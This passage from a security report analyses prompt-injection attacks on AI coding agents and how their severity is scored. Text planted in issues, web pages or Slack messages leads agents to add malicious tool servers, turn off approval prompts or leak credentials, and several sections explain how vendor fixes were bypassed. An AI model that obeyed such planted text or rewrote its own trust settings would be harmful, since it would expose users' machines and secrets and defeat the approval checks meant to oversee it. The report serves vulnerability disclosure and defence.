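The agent saves edits immediately because, as GitHub explains, it works step by step across several files. Requiring approval for every edit would slow down much of its work and add to confirmation fatigue. Requiring approval only for edits to settings files would disrupt its work much less, because most coding tasks don't touch those files. A developer who wants the agent to add an MCP server can approve that edit.

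### One write permission or many carriers

Disconnecting Cursor from Slack would have stopped the published CurXecute attack, but Abu points out that issue trackers, customer-support inboxes and search engines could carry the same text. Each would have needed a separate defence, as would any server connected later. If the agent couldn't write to the list of servers, the attack would fail at its last stage whichever carrier had brought the text.

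The same block would work against visible and hidden text, including wordings that no filter recognises. It would also work when the model follows the injected instructions.

It wouldn't stop every harmful action, though. Stepankin stole a login token without changing any settings, and agents in Liu and colleagues' tests put harmful commands in source code without changing any either. Defenders therefore still have reason to filter carriers.

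### The IDEsaster survey

In December 2025 Marzouk, one of the researchers Microsoft had credited, published a survey of AI code editors and extensions called "IDEsaster". (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs.) The Hacker News (2025) reports that he found more than 30 flaws over six months, 24 of which received CVEs. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline and Kiro, an editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

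The flaws combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the products. Marzouk was most surprised that several "universal attack chains" worked against every AI editor he tested. This is good evidence that the problem lay in a common design rather than one company's mistake. Editors have long been able to run whatever program a settings file names. That was reasonable when only people changed the settings, but vendors then added agents that could change them too.

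The survey includes the Copilot flaw and CVE-2025-54130, a close relative of CurXecute, so it is only partly independent of the August disclosures. Debian's *CVE-2025-54130* describes the same problem as CurXecute: Cursor treated creating a dotfile differently from editing one. Here the dotfile holds the editor's settings instead of the list of servers. Cursor fixed both Cursor flaws in version 1.3.9.

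One design flaw can receive a separate CVE in each product, so the total does not mean that there are 30 different ways to attack an editor. Some of the chains steal data without running any code, so blocking changes to settings would have stopped an important group of Marzouk's attacks, but not necessarily all of them.

### Incomplete repairs

Removing the write permission closes the chain only if the vendor removes it for every relevant file. Cursor and VS Code both left gaps.

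In October 2025 Cursor disclosed that its check on sensitive files was case-sensitive, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025). Some computers ignore case in file names, so an agent following injected instructions could get past the check by changing the capitalization of a file's name. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7.

GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), published on November 11, explains that VS Code's new protection still let the agent create a sensitive file without the usual check. Cursor had closed the same gap in July. On the same day as GitHub's advisory, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed another way around the protection. An attacker with access to a repository could plant a file and wait for somebody to ask Copilot to review it.

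MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (February 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor that let an injected agent write to a project's Git settings, so that Git would later run the attacker's command outside the sandbox. Manifold's Git-settings attacks could not arrive in an ordinary clone, but here the agent can write the settings itself, so a clone containing planted text could be enough. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

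Vendors can easily leave these gaps because the dangerous files belong to many programs. A vendor has to protect its own settings and those of the underlying editor and Git. Rehberger adds that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent could rewrite another's settings. VS Code's rule covering all dotfiles is more robust than a list of file names because it also covers settings files its developers don't know about, provided their names begin with a dot.

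### The same flaw in 2026

In April 2026 a flaw very similar to CurXecute appeared in Windsurf, with web content as the carrier. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), text planted in HTML could make the agent add a malicious server to its own list, and Windsurf would then start the server without further action by the user.

Kiro had the problem more than once. AWS first fixed it on August 1, 2025, after Embrace The Red reported that Kiro's agent could change its editor and MCP settings. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) states that the new version asks for confirmation in "Supervised" mode. The fix did not cover Kiro's "Autopilot" mode.

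*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), published on July 20, describes a new attack on Kiro that Fishbein found with Eran Segal of the security company Kodem. The user asked Kiro to fetch a page that looked like ordinary documentation and follow its instructions, then approved Kiro's request for permission to fetch it. Tiny white text on the page led Kiro to add a server to its own list of servers. Kiro started the server, which sent the user's name and some details of the computer to the researchers.

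The user had approved only the fetch. Kiro sometimes displayed a question about the changed list, but it loaded the new list whatever the user answered. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts.

Fishbein writes that asking for a summary of the page would also be enough, but the published demonstration doesn't test this. The tests included Autopilot mode, which was the default for trusted folders, so AWS's earlier fix had left many users without the new confirmation. AWS had also described the earlier flaw as requiring "local system access", but this attack needed only a web page.

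Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw on February 11, 2026. AWS told them on April 3 that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. AWS did not issue a CVE for this flaw, but it did issue one for a similar flaw that the security company Cymulate had reported. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) says that Kiro's file-writing tool could reach files whose commands run when somebody opens a folder, and that version 0.11 fixed this. One change may have fixed both flaws, but neither account says so.

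### When nobody has to confirm

Most of these fixes make the agent ask the user for approval before acting, so they protect only users who have kept those prompts on. Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, from August 2026, describes an agent that could write outside the opened folder only if the user had chosen to approve edits automatically.

Many users choose such modes. In September 2025, VS Code's developers reported that people were turning off all approval prompts without thinking enough about the consequences. They added a prominent warning and renamed the setting, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. But by April 2026, VS Code also offered a preview mode called Autopilot, in which "Agents approve their own actions" (GitHub, 2026).

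A user in such a mode has already turned off the prompts that the agent would otherwise have to disable, so the first half of Rehberger's attack is unnecessary. Fishbein argues that the program should enforce limits on dangerous actions even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. For an agent that approves its own actions, that means a rule that blocks the edit or a sandbox whose settings the agent cannot reach. GitHub recommends running the agent in a container or on a separate virtual machine, which would also limit the damage if the agent ran a harmful command directly.

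## Which carriers needed the victim to act

In the disclosed cases, planted text has worked without any action by the victim only when an event, such as a new issue, started the agent. Researchers have shown this with issues, pull requests, comments and settings files. Attacks that began with a README, a rules file, a web page or a tool description have so far all needed the victim to make at least a routine request.

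The third column of this table leaves out settings that the victim had chosen earlier.

| Carrier and case | Who can write to it | What the victim did | Could a person have seen the text? | Real attack documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, GitHub MCP server | Anyone with a GitHub account | Asked about open issues and approved any tool calls not already allowed | Yes | No |
| Issue, Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | Nothing | Yes, in the title | Yes |
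| Pull request, Claude Code Security Review | Anyone with a GitHub account | Nothing | Yes, in the title | No |
| Pull request, Azure DevOps | Contributors to one of the organisation's projects | Asked for a review | No | No |
| README, Gemini CLI | The project's maintainers, or anyone whose change they accept | Asked about the code and approved a search for the session | Yes, inside a long licence | Attacks in four other READMEs, no known victim |
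| Settings files, Claude Code | The project's maintainers, or anyone whose change they accept | Started the agent in the folder | Yes, by opening the files | Malicious packages have installed Claude Code hooks |
| Rules file, Cursor and Copilot | The project's maintainers, or anyone whose change they accept | Asked for code | No | No |
| Web page, Antigravity | Anyone | Gave the agent the page's address | Barely, in one-point type | Many planted pages, no known theft like this one |
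| Tool description, WhatsApp | The server's operator | Installed the server, later asked for a message and confirmed it | Not in the version they approved | Attempts, no known victim |
| Slack message, Cursor | Anyone who can post in the channel | Asked for a summary | Yes | No |

The "yes" for Cline is partly an inference, because nobody has publicly confirmed how the publishing token was stolen, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes. The fourth column shows what a person could have seen, whether or not anyone was likely to read it.

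### How the agent started

The same carrier could require the victim to act in one attack but not in another. A stranger could file an issue against either Invariant Labs' Pacman game or Cline. The agent in the Pacman demonstration did nothing until the owner asked about the issues, whereas Cline's workflow started an agent each time someone opened one. Copilot's agent and the agent in GitLost both started when a person or an automated process assigned an issue, so the victim had to act only if a person assigned it.

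Settings files show the same pattern. On a developer's computer, somebody had to start Claude Code in the project's folder. Adversa AI found that on a build server, a settings file in a pull request could start a program without anyone's involvement. In its test, the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, reached the researchers' server seconds after the workflow began.

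A rules file has also steered an unattended agent, the second of OpenAI's two triage agents. But that attack began with an issue, and the first agent wrote the rules file.

Attacks through READMEs, web pages and tool descriptions may have always needed a user's request only because developers mostly explore unfamiliar projects, look up documentation and install tool servers at their own computers. An unattended agent can read such material too. Cline's triage agent, for example, had a tool for fetching web pages. The record so far therefore doesn't guarantee that attacks on unattended agents will need a request.

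### What "zero-click" means in the announcements

In older security usage, a zero-click attack works without the target doing anything, for example when a phone processes a malicious message on arrival. Announcements about AI agents often use the term more loosely.

The security company Lakera describes a "zero-click" attack on Cursor that begins with a shared Google document. Google lets anyone share a document with another user without notifying them, and the document then appears in that user's searches. In the demonstration, a developer asked Cursor to find a document such as the latest technical requirements. The agent found the attacker's document instead, followed the instructions in it and ran a script that stole credentials.

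The developer never opened the malicious document or knew it existed, so they couldn't have inspected it. Lakera contrasts this with earlier attacks in which the victim handed the agent a malicious file. But the developer did make a request, and had earlier allowed Cursor to run Python without the approval it requires by default.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* uses "zero-click" inconsistently. It lists zero-click prompt injection in both Windsurf and Cursor, but later calls Windsurf the only editor in which the attack required no user interaction. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* says the other products, including Cursor, asked for at least one approval before the agent could change its list of tool servers, so by the company's own account the label doesn't fit Cursor.

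According to the advisory, the vendors did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability if the user had approved the edit, even if the user didn't know what it contained. Only Windsurf's version received a CVE.

Even for Windsurf, the count of "zero" user actions depends on whether it includes actions taken before Windsurf processes the attacker's HTML. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) says that commands run "without further user interaction" once Windsurf processes the HTML, but it doesn't say what triggers the processing. In a code editor, the trigger would normally be a user's request. The severity data that the website vuln.today lists for the same flaw gives user interaction as "None", without the qualifier "further".

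*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) says that merely sharing a document or calendar invitation triggered a data leak in GeminiJack, an attack on Google's assistant for companies, Gemini Enterprise. However, the paper's table of incidents classifies the attack as one that works through retrieval, in which software looks up documents to help a model answer. Retrieval usually begins with a question, so an employee probably had to ask one before any data leaked.

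Adversa AI is more consistent. It calls its attack "one-click" on a developer's computer, where the user accepts a trust prompt, and "0-click" on a build server, where no prompt appears. But it doesn't count cloning the repository or starting the agent.

| Attack | Researchers' label | What the victim still did |
|---|---|---|
| Google document, Cursor | Zero-click | Asked for a document, having already allowed Python |
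| Planted HTML, Windsurf | Zero user interaction | Probably made a request that led Windsurf to the HTML |
| Settings files, developer's computer | One-click | Cloned the project, started the agent and accepted the trust prompt |
| Settings file, build server | 0-click | Nothing after setting up the workflow |

The attack on Cline's triage agent clearly did not require the maintainers to act, because they did nothing between the issue arriving and the agent starting.

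### Three borderline actions

When it is unclear whether something counts as the victim's action, it helps to ask whether the attacker has to wait for it and whether it gives the victim a chance to refuse this particular attack.

An earlier "Always Allow" choice meets neither condition. The victim may have made it months before the attacker wrote anything, and could not have been judging text that did not yet exist. It is better to treat the choice as part of the victim's setup. An attack that depends on it can reach fewer people but is no slower against those it can reach. The same reasoning applies to Cline, whose maintainers had chosen in December to let any GitHub user start the agent. If that choice counted as a victim action, almost every attack would involve one.

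Such choices can also cover more than people realise. Lakera explains that allowing Cursor to run one Python script without approval allowed it to run all of them. A user who did this to avoid repeatedly approving a harmless script therefore also allowed the attacker's script to run without approval.

Accepting a trust prompt counts as a victim action, because the victim does it during the attack and can refuse. It is less clear how much protection the prompt gives. Adversa AI compares Claude Code's prompt to one in VS Code that developers click through dozens of times a week, and none of the disclosures measures how many people refuse.

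Anthropic and Adversa AI disagree over whether acceptance is also informed consent, and counting it as an action doesn't settle that. A company can make the question less important by centrally blocking the tool servers that projects supply, but Adversa AI has rarely seen companies do so, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

Asking an agent to do its ordinary work is the hardest of the three to classify. It counts as an action because the attacker has to wait for the request. But the victim has no real chance to refuse, because a person who asks for a summary of bug reports is not deciding whether to trust the strangers who wrote them. Avoiding such requests would effectively mean not using the agent.

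### Who can plant the text, and how long it lasts

Exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use a weakness in practice, depends only partly on what the victim must do. The attacker also has to get text to the agent, which is much easier with some carriers than with others.

Issues are the carrier open to the most people. Nakibly and Babo found 35 attacks whose author's account still existed. The median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted, and only two were less than a month old. A project that ignored issues from brand-new accounts would have avoided very few of these attacks.

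Anyone can create a repository with a malicious README, but they then have to attract visitors to it. Nakibly and Babo scanned the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026 and found no hidden attacks. An established project already has visitors, but an attacker can reach them only by getting a change accepted or taking over a maintainer's account.

| Carrier | Choice of target | Who decides when the agent reads it | How long the text lasts |
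|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or pull request | A particular project | The attacker if the agent is unattended, otherwise the maintainers | Until somebody edits or deletes it |
| README, rules file or settings file | A particular project, but not which of its users | Whoever opens or works on the project | Until a change removes it, and longer in existing copies |
| Web page | Seldom a particular person | The user, or an agent searching the web | As long as the site's owner wants |
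| Tool description | People who have installed the server | The user, though the operator can choose when to change it | As long as the server stays installed |
| Shared document or message | A particular person or team | The user | Until somebody removes it |

Choosing the target matters most to an attacker who wants something specific, such as the right to publish a popular program. An issue lets the attacker choose a target very precisely. Many attackers in the census went after well-known projects, and some read the project's workflow first. A web page is a poor way to reach a particular developer, but it may suit an attacker who would accept any developer's passwords.

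Text that stays in place can also work more than once, because every agent that later reads it may follow it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, identifies this persistence as the main danger of indirect injection, more than the success of any single attempt. In Lakera's demonstration, the shared documents pointed to a script stored elsewhere, so the attacker could change their effect without editing them.

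### How reliably models obey

Published success rates vary too much to rank the carriers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of agents including Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor in which 50 to 80 percent of attacks succeeded. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) tested 30 injections in material such as emails, files and web pages. Seven succeeded on Codex (23.3 percent) and five on Claude Code (16.7 percent). Four of the five models in Nakibly and Babo's replay followed none of the real attacks.

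The tests used different models, wordings and permissions, any of which could explain the differences in results. A fair ranking would require testing the same model with equally well-written injections in every carrier. Even that would not cover settings files, which the agent's program applies regardless of how the model responds to them.

### When a routine request is hardly an obstacle

An attacker who needs the victim only to make a routine request can often just wait. People install coding agents to ask about issues, documents and unfamiliar code, so the request will probably come, and nothing about it will warn the victim. If the injected text stays in place and the attacker doesn't mind who the victim is, needing a request may do little more than delay the attack.

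The attacker can also make the right request more likely. Lakera's documents had generic titles, such as "Meeting Notes", and an attacker could share many of them across a company. Someone there would eventually ask an agent for something similar.

An attack is harder to carry out when it needs the user to make a particular request. The WhatsApp attack worked only if the agent had already listed the user's chats and the user then asked it to send a message. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the likelihood of a leak depended heavily on which task the user chose. They realistically assume that the attacker doesn't know the task in advance.

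Waiting for the victim to act can also be a problem because the attacker may need to act before a stolen password expires or a vendor fixes a flaw. In the meantime, somebody may find the injected text. Cline's triage agent started at once, so the person who attacked it could close the issue and change its title within minutes. An attacker who needs a maintainer to make a request has to leave the injection in place until then.

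Finally, a request usually means a person is nearby. The GitHub MCP server's owner had some chance of noticing an odd approval prompt or a strange pull request and stopping the agent. That chance is smaller if the user has turned off the prompts or is running several agents at once.

### Do resistant models make the carrier unimportant?

If models almost never follow injected instructions, it matters much less who can write an issue or whether anyone has to ask about it. Results for the newest models give this argument some support. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool descriptions, for example, only 0.4 percent of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded.

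A low success rate protects people only if the attacker gets few attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the coding scenarios of *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2.51 percent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 28 attempts and a 92 percent chance after 100. At 0.4 percent, the attacker would need 173 attempts for an even chance.

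These figures are only illustrations, because real attempts are not independent. A model that recognises one wording will probably recognise it again, and some attacks may never work on a given model. But the formula also leaves out an advantage for the attacker, who, Lakera notes, can refine the instructions in private until they work reliably, so that the victim sees only the final version.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends on how the agent starts. An attacker can quickly retry against an unattended agent by filing another issue, but must wait for the victim's next request if the agent runs only when asked. Planting text where many people's agents will read it gives the attacker more attempts, but doesn't help against one chosen target. A low success rate therefore protects a project with an unattended agent less than it protects a developer who occasionally asks about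 issues.

Attempts take little effort but risk detection. A model that recognises an injection may report it to the maintainers, as two of the Claude models in the replay often did. A hundred suspicious issues in one project would also attract attention, even if they all failed.

Not every agent runs a resistant model, and the smallest model in the replay, the kind that suits issue triage, did worst. Expensive models can also follow injections. Claude Opus 4.5, which Cline's workflow used, did so in all of Khan's tests, even though Anthropic had released it only a month before the maintainers set up the agent.

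## How the victim's action changes the severity score

Security teams often use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first, and whether a victim has to act can change a score by a full point. Most scores published for these attacks use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST owns and maintains. FIRST's specification for version 4.0, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), defines scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 to 10.0 as Critical. Many scorers still use version 3.1.

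A scorer chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a formula turns the values into a severity score. A line of abbreviations called a vector string records the choices so that others can check them.

### The exploitability metrics

Some metrics describe the damage: the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Others describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw. Version 3.1 has four of these exploitability metrics:

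- Attack vector (AV) is how remote the attacker can be. The values are Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical.
- Attack complexity (AC) is Low or High, depending on what the attacker has to overcome.
- Privileges required (PR) is the access the attacker needs beforehand: None, Low or High.
- User interaction (UI) is whether somebody other than the attacker has to take part.

Under FIRST's rules, an account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a privilege, so a stranger who files a GitHub issue normally needs no privileges. The scorer should also assume any configuration the attack requires. If a user chose "Always Allow" months ago, that choice is therefore part of the configuration and doesn't count as user interaction.

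In CVSS, "Local" covers a distant attacker who relies on somebody to open a malicious document, as well as an attacker at the keyboard. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* traces this to version 3, which moved attacks through files from Network to Local, and calls the change one of the bigger concerns about that version.

### One flaw, three scores

Version 3.1 assigns a number to each value. *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* gives the exploitability formula, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows how to combine the result with the impact. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it ("unchanged scope"), the equations are:

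Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high impact counts as 0.56, so a flaw with high impact on all three has an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873. A flaw that lets an attacker run any command on a developer's machine would normally have this score. If the attack also has low complexity and needs no privileges, the only metrics left to set are the attack vector and user interaction.

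| Attack | AV × AC × PR × UI | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no interaction | 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.887 | 9.8 |
| Network, interaction required | 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 | 2.835 | 8.8 |
| Local, interaction required | 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 | 1.835 | 7.8 |

If an attack requires the victim to act, its score drops by a full point and the flaw moves from Critical to High. If that action is opening a file, the scorer may also classify the attack as Local, which takes off another point.

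Low privileges and required interaction are both weighted 0.62. A flaw that requires an ordinary account but no action from a victim therefore scores 8.8, the same as a flaw that anyone can exploit once a victim acts.

CVSS version 3.1 has only two values for user interaction, None and Required. Asking for a summary of bug reports, accepting a trust prompt and installing a tool server all count as Required. A victim has a much better chance of stopping some of these attacks than others, but the value is the same.

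### None, Passive and Active

Version 4.0 replaces Required with two values, Passive and Active. Interaction is Passive if the victim does something limited and involuntary, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. It is Active if the victim deliberately interacts with the attacker's material or overrides a protection. FIRST's examples of Active interaction include accepting a security warning.

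CERT/CC's *User Interaction* shows that the definition's wording also changed from "a user" to "a human user, other than the attacker". An agent is not a human user, so nothing it does by itself counts as interaction. Cline's triage agent read the stranger's issue and ran the command without needing a person to take part, so the User Interaction value would be None.

The new definition also covers a "user-initiated process", such as an agent that reads issues because its owner asked it to. The owner's request counts as user interaction, so an attack through those issues doesn't score None.

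This table applies the definitions to the five kinds of victim action. The scores are for a flaw like the one above, with high impact on all three counts, not for the example cases.

| Victim's action | Example | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An issue starts Cline's triage agent | None, 9.8 | None, 9.3 |
| Routine request | A developer asks Cursor to summarise Slack messages | Required, 8.8 | Passive, 8.7 |
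| Opening a repository | Claude Code starts a project's server before the user answers the trust prompt | Required, 8.8 | Passive, 8.7 |
| Accepting a prompt | The user accepts Claude Code's trust prompt and a hook runs | Required, 8.8 | Active, 8.6 |
| Installing a tool server | The user adds the fact-of-the-day server | Required, 8.8 | Active, 8.6 |

The third row is debatable. Starting an agent in a folder that contains a planted settings file resembles running an application that calls a planted program, which FIRST gives as an example of Passive. But another scorer might call it Active because the victim deliberately downloaded the project.

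Choosing between Passive and Active user interaction hardly affects a CVSS 4.0 score. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups and asked experts to rank the groups. The grouping combines attack vector, privileges and user interaction into one measure with three levels. A flaw reaches the top level only if an attacker can use it over the network, with no privileges and no user interaction. An otherwise identical flaw that needs Passive or Active interaction falls in the second level, where a small adjustment separates the two. FIRST intends such adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

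The score falls by 0.6 when the attack needs the victim to make a routine request, and by only another 0.1 when it needs the victim to accept a warning. For agents, exploitability would suggest nearly the reverse, because a routine request hardly hinders an attacker, while a warning at least gives the victim a chance to refuse. Version 4.0 records this difference in the vector string, which is therefore a better guide than the score to what the victim had to do.

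### The published scores

All scores in this table use version 3.1 and assume high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The vector strings omit those three values. S shows whether the scope is unchanged (U) or changed (C).

| Flaw | Scorer | Score | Vector string |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot and Visual Studio | Microsoft | 7.8 | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U |
| CVE-2025-62222, Copilot Chat in VS Code | Microsoft | 8.8 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U |
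| CVE-2025-64660, Copilot and VS Code | Microsoft | 8.0 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:U |
| CVE-2025-54135, Cursor ("CurXecute") | GitHub | 8.5 | AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:C |
| CVE-2025-54135, Cursor ("CurXecute") | NVD | 9.8 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U |
| CVE-2025-54136, Cursor ("MCPoison") | GitHub | 7.2 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U |
| CVE-2025-54136, Cursor ("MCPoison") | NVD | 8.8 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U |
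| CVE-2025-54130, Cursor | GitHub | 7.5 | AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:U |

GitHub is listed as a scorer of Cursor's flaws because it assigns CVEs for projects that publish their advisories on GitHub. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may publish its own score alongside a vendor's. NVD scores only a flaw's lasting characteristics, so its scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

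Microsoft's three scores follow the formula closely. Microsoft says CVE-2025-53773, the flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approval prompts, lets an attacker run code "locally". It classes CVE-2025-62222 as Network, and GCVE's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's explanation that a remote attacker writes a malicious GitHub issue and the user has to enable a particular mode on that issue. The two scores differ by one point, entirely because one flaw is classed as Local and the other as Network.

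That difference is hard to justify by the flaws themselves. Rehberger tested CVE-2025-53773 with a source file, but a GitHub issue could have carried the same text, as one did in Stepankin's similar test. If the scorer had assumed an issue instead of a file, the Copilot flaw would probably have scored 8.8 as well. A flaw that attackers can exploit through many carriers gets a single score, which can depend on the carrier the scorer chooses.

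A score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the victim, as Microsoft's third score did. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), Microsoft first published the flaw as a security feature bypass and scored it 5.7. In the later entry, which STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft described it as a way to run code and scored it 8.0. The exploitability values are the same in both entries, but Microsoft raised the impact on confidentiality and availability from none to high.

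### Where the scorers disagree

GitHub scores CurXecute, the attack that began with a Slack message, at 8.5, while NVD scores it at 9.8. vuln.today's *Cursor CVE-2025-54135* (2025) attributes the 8.5 to GitHub's advisory, and CVELogic's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* gives the vector string behind it. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135* lists NVD's score. A score of 8.6 has also circulated.

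The two scorers chose different values for complexity, privileges and scope. GitHub may have chosen high complexity because the attack works only if the project does not yet have a list of tool servers. The attacker also needs an account that can post in the victim's Slack channel. A privileges value of Low is reasonable for a company's workspace, where getting an account is a real obstacle, but None fits better for an open community that anyone can join. Neither scorer is clearly wrong, because the flaw lets in text from any tool server the victim has connected.

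GitHub's own scores are not entirely consistent either. It gave 7.5 to CVE-2025-54130, a flaw similar to CurXecute, according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-54130* (2025). Both flaws let an injected agent create a settings file that Cursor then applied, yet their vector strings differ, though only in scope.

GitHub and NVD both score CurXecute as needing no user interaction. But the victim in Abu's demonstration had to ask the agent to summarize their messages, which should count as interaction. According to the CVE's description, the attack works "without user approval", and the scorers may have treated the lack of approval as a lack of interaction. Counting the request as interaction would lower GitHub's score from 8.5 to 8.0 and NVD's from 9.8 to 8.8.

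The same mistake makes it unsafe to compare CurXecute's score with that of the Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773), where the victim also made only a routine request. NVD scored CurXecute 9.8 and Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 7.8 because their vector strings differ on attack vector and user interaction. All the other values are the same.

GitHub and NVD disagreed about the privileges an attacker needed to exploit MCPoison, the flaw that Charikov and colleagues found. The attacker needed permission to change a repository the victim already worked on. GitHub treated this as a high privilege and scored the flaw 7.2, which appears in the CVE Program's record. NVD treated it as a low privilege and scored the flaw 8.8. NVD's choice seems better because FIRST reserves High for significant control, such as an administrator's, and many ordinary developers can change their team's repository.

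Both scorers again marked MCPoison as requiring no user interaction. They had some reason to, since the victim had approved the harmless server earlier, and an earlier choice can count as configuration. But the victim still had to reopen the project before the new command ran. Counting that as interaction would lower NVD's score to 8.0 and GitHub's to 6.8, which is Medium.

The version of CVSS can matter too. CVE-2025-54133 is a Cursor flaw in which the victim clicks a malicious link and then confirms the installation of a tool server in a dialog that hides part of the command. Inventive HQ's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025) lists a score of 9.6 under version 3.1, with interaction required. CVELogic's *Cursor's MCP Install Deeplink Does Not Show Arguments in its User-Dialog* lists 5.3 under version 4.0. The victim's two clicks can't explain the gap, because a high-impact flaw that requires Active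 interaction still scores 8.6 under version 4.0. The version 4.0 scorer must have rated something else as less severe, most likely the damage.

NVD lists only Microsoft's score for CVE-2025-62222, according to GCVE. Cybersecurity Help's *Command Injection in Microsoft Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds a CVSS 4.0 vector string that sets user interaction to Active, which fits an attack in which the user has to enable a mode on the attacker's issue.

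### Attacks that never get a score

Several of the disclosed attacks have no CVE, so a team that uses CVE records to decide what to fix will not find them there. These include the Azure DevOps attack (as of July 22, 2026), the Kiro flaw that Fishbein and Segal found and, apparently, the leak through the GitHub MCP server that Invariant Labs reported.

Anyone can still work out a CVSS score for these attacks. If the only damage in the GitHub MCP case is a high loss of confidentiality and the attacker needs no privileges, version 3.1 gives 6.5 (Medium), because the owner had to ask the agent about the issues. Noma's GitLost attack leaked private files in much the same way, but an automation started the agent, so it scores 7.5 (High) on the same assumptions.

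Cline's case led to a published severity rating, but it covers the tampered npm package rather than the injected instructions. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reproduces GitHub's reviewed advisory on the package, which rates the severity as low and gives no CVSS vector string. The rating is fair for the package, because the added program was legitimate and users could remove it.

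The advisory doesn't mention the prompt injection that had exposed Cline's publishing credentials. That weakness would get a very different score under CVSS 3.1. The attack needed no privileges and no action by a maintainer, so the score would be 9.8 if the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability were all rated high.

A practical reason not to publish such a score was that the weakness was in Cline's own workflow, which its users couldn't update. But other projects had copied the risky setting from Anthropic's example, and a team that saw only the low rating would have had no reason to check its own workflows.

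### Scoring a model that obeys only sometimes

An attack on an ordinary flaw usually works every time the attacker meets its conditions, but an injection may fail because the model doesn't follow it. The existing metrics can reflect this only roughly.

Vendors train models to resist injection, but the need to get past that training does not by itself make attack complexity high. FIRST's CVSS 4.0 specification says that complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. High complexity is for a defence that always stops an attacker who does nothing to overcome it.

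Version 4.0's new metric, attack requirements (AT), fits better. It covers conditions that arise from how the system runs and that the attacker doesn't fully control. The standard example is a race condition, in which an attack succeeds only if two events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try repeatedly. The value is None if the attack works in all or most instances, and Present otherwise. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code worked 80 percent of the time, so its value would be None. The value would be Present for an attack that works 2.51 percent of the time, the average in the coding scenarios of the public competition.

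A yes-or-no value treats a success rate of 40 percent like one of 0.4 percent. The rate also depends on the model, and many agents let the user choose one. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, it ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 percent. FIRST's rule about configurations suggests scoring the agent with the model that follows injected instructions most often, but that score would be too high for users of more resistant models. Their organisations can correct for this with version 4.0's environmental metrics, which adapt a published score to local conditions.

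The existing metrics still have a strong practical advantage because their results are comparable with scores for other software. To use them, scorers only need to treat a routine request as Passive interaction and state which model they tested.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, proposes adding to the CVSS score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to March 19, 2026. The system starts with a version 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

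AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether attackers have a working exploit, and is 0.97 by default. M is 1 with no effective defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

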